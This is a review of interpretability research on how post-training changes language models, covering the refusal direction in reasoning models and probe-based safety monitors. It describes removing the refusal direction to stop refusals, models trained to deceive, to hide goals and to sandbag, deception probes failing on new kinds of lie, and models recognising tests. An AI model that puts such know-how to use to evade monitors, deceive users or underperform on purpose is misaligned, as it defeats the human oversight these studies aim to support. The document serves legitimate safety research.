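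Crosscoders of this type can have the distortion described earlier, so the number of exclusive features is uncertain. The contrast between the two kinds of training is more reliable, because both were measured the same way. It also agrees with work on circuits. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning and distillation brought many new attention heads into use, while reinforcement learning brought in far fewer.

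Shi and colleagues claim to have found the features that let reinforcement learning improve performance on tasks outside mathematics. They picked questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, then looked for features that were more active in the trained model on those questions. Fifty features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one met this criterion on all five tests. Switching them off made the trained models fail on 14–46% of the selected questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected the answers to 12–56%.

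Shi and colleagues selected questions that the trained model answers correctly and the base model gets wrong, which weakens this evidence. On these questions, any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. PIQA, one of two further tests, has two possible answers per question, so a base model that changes a wrong answer is bound to be right. Amplification corrected 28% and 33% of the selected PIQA questions, but it may just have changed about a third of the answers. Without a comparison with random features, we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to the features they identified.

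### Small steps and small changes

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, saving 20 checkpoints from each run. Fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities quickly and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning changed them slowly and much less. Both methods changed the query and key weights, which determine which tokens an attention head attends to, more than other weights. Fine-tuning made larger changes overall and also affected the MLPs in the middle layers more. The researchers suspected that these MLP changes had damaged the model's factual knowledge, but freezing the MLPs during training gave inconclusive results.

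Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. Runs with different seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than expected by chance. However, the changed weights were spread across nearly all of a model's weight matrices, so an engineer could not expect the same result after freezing most layers. The update to each matrix was also nearly full-rank, meaning it could affect activations in almost every direction, so the small number of changed weights does not imply a simple change in the calculation.

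The difference in learning rates seriously confounds the comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Rajani and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both used a rate about fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so each update could move the weights much further. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried higher rates for reinforcement learning, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse than it started. Small steps may also help explain why so many weights appear unchanged. In the number format Rajani and colleagues used, the values nearest to a weight of 0.01 are about 0.00006 away, so rounding can erase an update of 0.000001.

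These results fairly describe what current training recipes do, but they don't establish that training on rewards inherently changes a model less than training on examples. The difference could come from the learning rate. Reinforcement learning also brought only modest gains in mathematics in Rajani and colleagues' experiment, and a model that learns little would be expected to change less. A better comparison would measure the internal change per point of accuracy gained, over runs long enough to produce large gains.

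### Evidence that more has changed

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found widespread effects of reinforcement learning. They treated each attention layer and MLP as a point in a graph and estimated the importance of the connections between them. For a component with output O that feeds a later activation H, the estimated effect of removing the connection is

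−⟨∇_H L, O⟩,

where L is the model's loss on its own answer. The researchers compared models of about 7 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems that both versions solved with answers of similar length.

In the three pairs trained on answers the model generated during training, connections generally became stronger, and importance was spread more evenly among them. On one set of problems, average strength rose by 7% in a DeepSeek model and 13% in a Mistral model. A fourth pair, trained on a fixed set of preference comparisons, showed no consistent change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks* had found that both kinds of training change only a small share of the weights, so two methods can both make sparse weight changes but differ in how they affect the flow of signals through the model.

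Connections can get stronger while features stay the same. If a circuit keeps its heads but passes on a clearer signal, as in the box task, a map of the circuit stays correct but measurements of its strength go out of date. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the broader spread of signals caused the improvement in reasoning. They also started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison does not cover the first stage of training after the base model.

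In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report features that exist only in a reasoning model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and searched for features active around ten words typical of its reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They inspected 200 candidates by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying one of them raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30.

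To find out where the features came from, Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and ordinary text, then retrained it in stages, switching to the reasoning model and to reasoning text one at a time. None of the 46 features appeared at first. Switching only the text produced 4% of them, and switching only the model produced none. After both switches, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which came first. The features therefore seem to need both, although the method missed at least 40% of them even in the model where they were first found. Galichin and colleagues warn that it can also miss a feature whose direction training has rotated.

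The model was distilled, so this result is consistent with that of Venhoff and colleagues, who also concluded that distillation adds something, but it is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Such features may also not represent reasoning at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) tested candidate features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of them became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to help find other non-reasoning text that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. A search that starts from words typical of reasoning, like that of Galichin and colleagues, is especially likely to find features for the words themselves.

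*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes a model's tool use after reinforcement learning to one feature. But the crosscoder's settings mattered a great deal. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, one model's tool-use score ranged from 35 to 67 across eight versions of the crosscoder.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

A related debate concerns what models can do after reinforcement learning. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

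pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning do better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models overtake them when both get several hundred attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. If training makes the model always solve the first and never the second, its average on one attempt rises from 10% to 50%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only one. On this view, training makes the model more likely to produce some of the solutions the base model could already find, and causes it to lose others.

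*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) rechecks the evidence with paired comparisons on the same problems. In one pair of models, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers but only 12.2% of the trained model's. With a limit of 16,000, the figures were 15.5% and 1.9%. Some of the apparent gain from training can therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. The paper also rejects the assumption that a problem's success rate before training determines its success rate afterwards. In every pair it examined, the results contradicted a rule in which training simply raises the rate on easy problems and lowers it on the hardest.

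Hu, Gu and colleagues describe other work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. Experiments with artificial tasks suggest how both results can be right. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when earlier training had supplied the separate skills, but did much less when that training had consisted of whole solutions. This also helps in interpreting Venhoff and colleagues' title. A model that learns when to apply familiar steps may solve problems that its base model would almost never solve, even if it uses the same mechanisms.

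### Readability of the chain of thought

Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that light training may select among human-like styles the model learned in pretraining, while heavy training can push the model towards reasoning that is hard for people to read and no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. It includes no measurements and does not identify the point in training at which this change would begin.

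Some evidence supports this concern. Hu, Gu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's developers found that reinforcement learning alone produced badly structured text and mixed languages, and that an initial round of supervised fine-tuning corrected this. But readable text can also be misleading. The distilled model studied with transcoder adapters wrote "Wait" in clear English without any detectable check of its answer. Researchers who rely on the chain of thought therefore need to test whether it corresponds to the model's computation, even when it makes sense.

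### From small open models to frontier training

Most of the studies of features or circuits used models with at most 8 billion weights, though Venhoff and colleagues went up to 32 billion. The reinforcement learning behind these models mostly used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Shi and colleagues went through theirs only once. Leading developers now train models for long tasks with tools and combine several rounds of training. The S-shaped curves mentioned earlier can predict how rewards grow over a longer run, but not whether the same features and circuits will still produce them.

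Steering may also recover less of the gain from reasoning training in larger models. On the two harder sets of problems in Venhoff and colleagues' study, it recovered 83–107% of the gain in the two smaller ORZ models but only 49–60% in the two larger ones. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model had the highest recovery on grade-school problems. Still, the results do not support the assumption that steering a base model would explain most of a frontier model's reasoning.

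The meaning of "base model" is also changing. Some base models, such as Olmo 3's, have already been trained on written-out reasoning, so a later stage will seem to add less. Researchers would reach a different conclusion if they compared the same final model with an earlier version.

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 and Beam use, combines the model's own answers with a teacher's targets, so it fits neither side of the main comparison. None of the studies above examined it. They also mostly report averages over many features or problems, which don't show whether a particular feature, such as the refusal direction, still works after training.

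## Refusal, from chat models to reasoning models

Averages over many features can hide what happens to a single one. The refusal direction is the most closely studied single feature in safety research. Researchers found it in chat models in 2024 and have since looked for it repeatedly in reasoning models. These searches are the best-documented recheck of any safety finding.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

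Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal cause of these refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. As in the sentiment experiments, they computed the difference between two average activations. They subtracted the average for harmless requests, which the model accepted, from the average for harmful ones, which it refused.

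In every model, one such direction largely governed refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Other abilities barely changed. The direction was therefore necessary for refusal, sufficient to cause it and fairly specific to it. Few findings about language models meet all three conditions. Arditi and colleagues still warned that the result might not hold in models they had not tested. They also left open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

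Later work on chat models found more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals made because a request is unsafe, unclear, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled one another most. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this happens because the kinds share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal in a chat model even though the model represents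 refusal in several ways.

### Harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined what the direction represents. They compared ordinary requests with ones that chat models handled wrongly, by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Activations at the first position seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and those at the second whether the model was about to refuse.

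This could have another explanation, because a model might accept a harmful request after misjudging it. Steering alone could not settle the matter, since adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, so the model treated the request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no.

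The two directions also responded differently to further training. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the representation of harm hardly changed. Some techniques for bypassing safety training likewise weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. *HARC* (2026) again found the two directions separable. Its defence uses fine-tuning to tie them together, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful.

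### Why a chain of thought could matter

A chat model has to settle on refusal or compliance before the first word of its answer, because that word usually commits it to one or the other. Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction just before this point. A reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens, in which it can raise an objection, look for a harmless reading of the request and return to the objection before it answers. A direction measured at the end of the request might therefore capture only the model's initial leaning.

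Chance also affects refusal more in reasoning models. Models choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce very different chains of thought, which may lead to different outcomes. A researcher who samples one answer per request can't tell whether the request or the chain of thought determined the outcome.

### Resampling the chain of thought

A study first released in July 2025 and heavily revised in May 2026 separated the two by resampling. The researchers used four open reasoning models: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (one based on Llama, the other on Qwen), Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They count the first three as distilled and GPT-OSS-20B as trained by reinforcement learning. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five existing test sets. They added 500 borderline requests for the comparison of variance because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many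 of the original ones.

For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, and for each chain it wrote five final answers. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge and scored every answer, including its own, from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help with the harmful request). The researchers then compared two quantities for each request i:

spread over all answers = σ(all 25 scores for i),

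spread with the chain fixed = average over chains j of σ(the 5 scores for chain j),

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that three chains always lead to refusal and two always lead to full compliance. The first quantity is then 0.49 and the second is 0. If the chain had no influence, the two would be about the same.

| Model | Spread over all answers | Spread with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|
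| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread fell in every model once the chain was fixed. The smaller sample could account for some of this drop, because five answers often miss a rare outcome that 25 would include. If every answer were a plain refusal or full compliance, this effect alone could cut the average spread by more than half, but not by the 93% seen in GPT-OSS-20B. As more direct evidence of the chain's influence, the researchers found requests in both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B that the model always refused after some chains and always fully complied with after others.

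To find where in the chain the outcome becomes fixed, they next cut chains off after successive sentences, let the model continue from each point ten times, and tracked the average score. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence alone could settle the outcome for some requests. One opening could lead to consistent refusal and another, with nearly the same meaning, to consistent compliance. The openings had similar effects when given to the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome shifted more gradually over the chain.

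The researchers suggest that a distilled model may imitate the form of its teacher's deliberation without acquiring the full function of that deliberation. If so, safety findings from small distilled models would be a poor guide to models trained with rewards. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the distilled Llama model in size and architecture, and one reward-trained model is not enough to identify the cause. The transfer between the two distilled models is consistent with both having inherited something from DeepSeek-R1, though the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

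### A weaker and less separable direction

In the same study, researchers looked for a refusal direction in each model by subtracting averages, once from activations at the end of the request and once from activations during the chain of thought. Erasing either direction made refusals much rarer in all four models across 487 test requests. On 24 requests that every model normally refused, average scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the direction. These averages are rough because scores varied widely even within one model and there were only 24 requests. The researchers also counted unfinished answers as 0. They conclude that the direction controls refusal less reliably than in chat models.

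Erasing the direction also did more damage. Performance on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning fell in ten of twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30%. In one version of the test, GPT-OSS-20B left about 40% of answers unfinished, and some chains of thought turned into endless loops or gibberish. In a reasoning model, this direction seems to overlap with activity that the model needs for other work. The direction found at the end of a request also had low cosine similarity to the one found during the reasoning, so the activity that distinguishes refusal differs between those two points.

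The first version, from July 2025, reached different conclusions. It studied only the distilled Llama model and centred on a "caution" direction in that model's chain of thought, which predicted whether the model would comply and could be used to change whether it did. This suggested that the 2024 finding had carried over, with the decision moved to a later place. After adding three models, the researchers no longer describe one place or one clean direction. They emphasise the influence of the chain of thought, the differences between models and the harm to other abilities.

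### How early the outcome is readable

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that the chain of thought contributes much less to refusal than it appears to. They studied Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, using 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones. They used a probe to predict from the activations at the first token of the chain whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random refused case above a random accepted one, was 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only the text of that token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before any visible reasoning.

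*First Token Matters* (2026) helps to explain why the text reveals so little. It used the logit lens to see which words each layer favours at the start of reasoning, and found that the last layers ranked typical refusal words low whether or not the model eventually refused. The cooperative tone in which chains of thought tend to begin therefore hides a difference that is still visible in the activations.

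A prediction from the first token does not prove that the later reasoning is idle, so Ri and colleagues also tested its effect. They cut chains off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure is the average of

4q(1 − q).

The measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only eight answers, deciding each one by a fair coin flip would give an average of 0.875. All four models were already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain of thought.

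They also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome either way. Where reasoning changed the outcome, GPT-OSS-20B refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the other three models tended to comply with both more often, so no model improved on both kinds of request.

In 15–34% of chains, the text switched from arguments for refusing to arguments for helping, or the reverse. Of these switches, 71–92% had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the text. Genuine deliberation about safety therefore occurs in these models, but rarely.

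Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, and their conclusions about GPT-OSS-20B seem to conflict. The choice of requests probably explains most of the conflict. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, and for most requests the chain makes little difference. In the resampling study too, GPT-OSS-20B's answers to a given request had an average spread of only 0.045. That study found the gradual shift on requests chosen because different chains had led to different outcomes. A direction or probe at the end of the request may therefore work well on average but still fail on requests that a model might either refuse or answer.

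### A signal lost before the answer

In some reasoning models, the refusal signal lasts through most of the reasoning and then drops sharply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, examined ten reasoning models, five trained by reinforcement learning and five distilled. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token of the chain of thought. In models with poor safety records, the refusal score for harmful requests rose, levelled off about as high as in well-behaved models, and fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

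The drop occurs at the formatting tokens that close the chain of thought. These tokens are nearly the same in every response, so the difference must come from what attention brings in from earlier text. Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each attention head's output separately and found a small number of heads that pushed the score down. When they disabled 3% of the heads, harmful answers fell below 10% on their tests. This change in behaviour is causal evidence, beyond the probe scores, that the heads suppress refusal.

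The plateau is harder to interpret. The probe's examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers from everyday conversations, so it could as easily have learned to detect a harmful subject as an intention to refuse. Since Zhao and colleagues had found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a high score in the middle of the chain may mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. On that reading, these models recognise the harm throughout but never form a lasting intention to refuse.

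This pattern can be reconciled with Ri and colleagues' finding that cases ending in refusal and cases ending in compliance were easiest to tell apart at the two ends of the chain and harder in the middle. If the refusal score collapses only where the model goes on to comply, the two groups will move apart just before the answer.

For the repair, Yin and colleagues ranked training examples by

|average score on the plateau − score at the last token|

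and fine-tuned the models only on those with the largest gap. Less than 2% of the safety data then gave an improvement similar to that from the full set. This is good evidence that the gap identifies useful examples. A fall in harmful answers is not enough to establish a full repair, however. Ri and colleagues tested six other methods of safety training and found that most moved models along a trade-off. One reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

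### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of these reasoning models. One represents how harmful a request seems before any deliberation, another represents whether the chain of thought fits the request, and the third is a standard refusal direction.

Of the three directions, the refusal direction best separated refused from accepted requests, but it was poor for controlling the model because steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. Steering along the harm direction changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities. Steering along the mismatch direction changed how closely the answer followed the reasoning. Steering one way made the model comply abruptly, and steering the other way made it doubt itself and repeat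 itself.

The researchers conclude that refusal in this model comes from an interaction between an early harm signal, the written reasoning and a mechanism that determines which of them prevails. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, reach a similar conclusion about a distilled model, in which refusal depends jointly on activations and the chain of thought. The refusal direction in GPT-OSS-120B had carried over perfectly well by the usual measure of separation, and only the causal test showed the change.

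### Result, regularity, method and principle

There is least evidence that the individual vectors of 2024 have lasted. In the experiments above, researchers computed new directions for each reasoning model, so they did not test whether a chat model's vector still works in a reasoning model trained from the same weights. One reason to doubt it is that even within one reasoning model, the direction at the end of the request differs from the one during the chain. Another is that the direction also changes earlier in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the refusal direction of a finished chat model with that of its version from before safety training. The cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the value for a matched control, but the two directions were still nearly perpendicular.

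The original finding still holds for chat models, but only part of it holds for reasoning models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models refuse more often, with a large effect in Llama and a fairly small one in Gemma. Every reasoning model in the resampling study also had a direction that influenced refusal. But the stronger claim that made the original finding remarkable, that a single direction controls refusal with almost no harm to anything else, failed for those reasoning models.

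Subtracting averages is still the standard method, and researchers now apply it to new questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge and a harmful request. For reasoning models, researchers kept the subtraction but had to change the procedure around it. They had to choose whether to measure at the request or in the chain of thought, sample many chains for each request, and check for damage to other abilities. A researcher who reused the 2024 procedure with one answer per request would have found a direction but missed most of what had changed.

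The most plausible principle is that pretraining gives a model a representation of harm, and later training attaches refusal to it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* supports this with a causal test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that exchanged activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. A single harm dimension influenced refusal nearly as much as a broader set of moral dimensions did, whereas the model's moral judgements depended on the broader set as well. The test covers only one model, and measurements on Llama 3.1 8B pointed to a wider basis for refusal. Still, the principle fits the evidence that representations of harm survive fine-tuning that removes refusal, as well as the separate harm signal in GPT-OSS-120B.

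This principle suggests that the harm signal should carry over to reasoning models better than the link from harm to refusal, which is roughly what researchers have found. It does not predict when in a chain of thought the link takes effect, or why some models lose the signal just before they answer. Olmo 3 could help investigate this because it has both a chat version and a reasoning version. The causal test above used the chat version, while Ri and colleagues used the reasoning version with different measures. Running the same causal test on both versions would show much more directly how reasoning training affects refusal.

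## Internal safety monitors in reasoning models and agents

A probe that reads a model's activations could warn an operator that the model is lying or helping with a crime. Running the probe takes little extra compute, because the model produces the activations anyway. But as with the refusal direction, researchers developed most of these probes on chat models and short prompts. The probes are useful as safeguards only if they still work when a model reasons at length, reads a million tokens or acts for many steps.

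### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential deception probe in 2025. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes it, they trained the probe on models they told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it in scenarios where a model deceived without being told to, including one about insider trading. They reported a 96% detection rate on a role-playing test, at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers.

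Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%, so the original figure was too high even for the original setting.

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained the same kind of probe afresh on each of 31 open models with up to a trillion weights, many of them reasoning models. They measured

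balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2,

which is 0.5 for guessing. On lies that a prompt had induced, the median was 0.84, and more capable models tended to score higher. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, likewise found that probes were 70–80% accurate in models with more than 7 billion weights and over 90% accurate in the versions fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to reason does not, by itself, seem to hide deception from a probe.

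Lies that come from training are harder to study. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, in which case it isn't lying. To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models that mentioned a hidden belief or habit in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

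On these models, the 2025 probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The drops can differ this much because only balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks most lies above most honest answers.

When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was again at chance, so this kind of lie was enough to defeat it without fine-tuning. A second probe, trained on the model's reply to the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, so training does seem to matter for that probe. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had used the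 chain of thought to confirm the lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar failure in a chat model with 24 billion weights. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48 across four kinds of lie that they had not been trained on, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the kind of lie being tested. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, a standard probe scored 0.13, so it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. The activations do contain information about these lies, but a probe trained on other lies can rank them as less deceptive than honest answers. Mislabelled examples may account for part of the failure. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on a closely related test, which also puts models under pressure to help with something harmful, and it contradicted 34% of the labels for lies.

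### More examples and a follow-up question

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results on most of the same hidden-behaviour models. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 types and trained four kinds of probe on them, including a small transformer that reads six layers at once. In half of the conversations, the model's last reply was false according to the conversation itself or to common knowledge.

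To test an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is

contrast = s(Yes) − s(No),

where s is the probe's estimate that the reply is false. After a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is a confession, so the contrast is high. After an honest answer it is low. Anything that raises both estimates equally, such as a suspicious subject, cancels out.

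The researchers tested eight models with a hidden goal or belief, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and just over 0.8 for the two that hid the user's gender. It was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this, which suggests that without the example the model may not have represented itself as underperforming.

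These scores are well above the 0.75 that both of Cooney and colleagues' probes reached, but the comparison favors Hollinsworth and colleagues because they removed doubtful cases. They kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and the honest denials that it did not. A much simpler measure, which compares the probabilities that the model itself gives to admitting and to denying, matched their transformer probe's median AUROC of 0.91. The large training set may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement.

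### Misuse probes and long inputs

Google's Gemini has to handle inputs far longer than the ones in these experiments. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer for every token of the prompt and combines them into a single score. The researchers wanted to train only on short prompts. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory.

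An average over all tokens fails on long prompts, since a short harmful passage barely changes it. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and its training determines which tokens get more weight. For one attention head,

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the processed activation at token j, q sets the weights and v measures harmfulness. This is better, but length still dilutes it. Suppose that a revealing token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, it supplies 75% of the score. Among 900,000, it supplies 0.3%. In the tests, the attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones.

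Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a maximum, in a design they call MultiMax:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ),

with one term for each attention head h. Extra tokens cannot dilute a maximum. They can raise it by accident, however, because a longer prompt has more chances to include an innocent token with a high score. One version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The design that the researchers selected takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and then the maximum over all stretches. A single odd token now has less influence, and the rest of the prompt cannot drown out a harmful passage.

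| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Ten-token stretches | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

The redesign did almost as well on long prompts as the far more expensive training. It helped much less with conversations that become harmful over several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. When prompted to classify the conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of these attacks, about half as many as the selected probe. The probe also missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised.

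These weaknesses are a reason to combine methods. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than either achieved alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of the two can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on this work. The study covered only what users send to the model, not the model's own output or agents at work, so its results don't show how well these methods detect a harmful task that develops through the model's actions.

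Steering also has difficulties with unfamiliar text. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues as one of the promising results on how well steering generalizes, but they report that steering vectors from one dataset often weaken on related tasks. They also warn that a vector can stop working without producing an error message. An operator would have to keep measuring its effect in use.

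### Character traits and hidden personas

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait alone, and developers can use it to monitor or steer a model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in strategic games. As in the sentiment and refusal experiments, it finds the direction by taking the difference between average activations, in this case for altruistic and unaltruistic answers to the same questions. The games are a new task for the method, but Qwen 2.5-7B is a small chat model, so the study does not show how such a direction behaves during long reasoning.

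Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause and found features that resembled personas, including a toxic one that strongly influenced the misbehaviour.

*Telling FIBS* has evidence from a reasoning model that bears on both findings. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so when the system prompt marked the customer as a business, but to behave normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense not believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who examines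 a model while the harmful persona is inactive could get a clean result from a working probe.

These experiments do not measure trait directions or misalignment features in an agent that uses tools. An agent may move between several roles in one task, and the business-customer result suggests that a monitor's reading could change with each role.

### Representations of being tested

Models also represent whether they are being tested, which affects how far one can trust the other results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from those in ordinary use, although nobody had trained the models to make this distinction. It concluded that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial.

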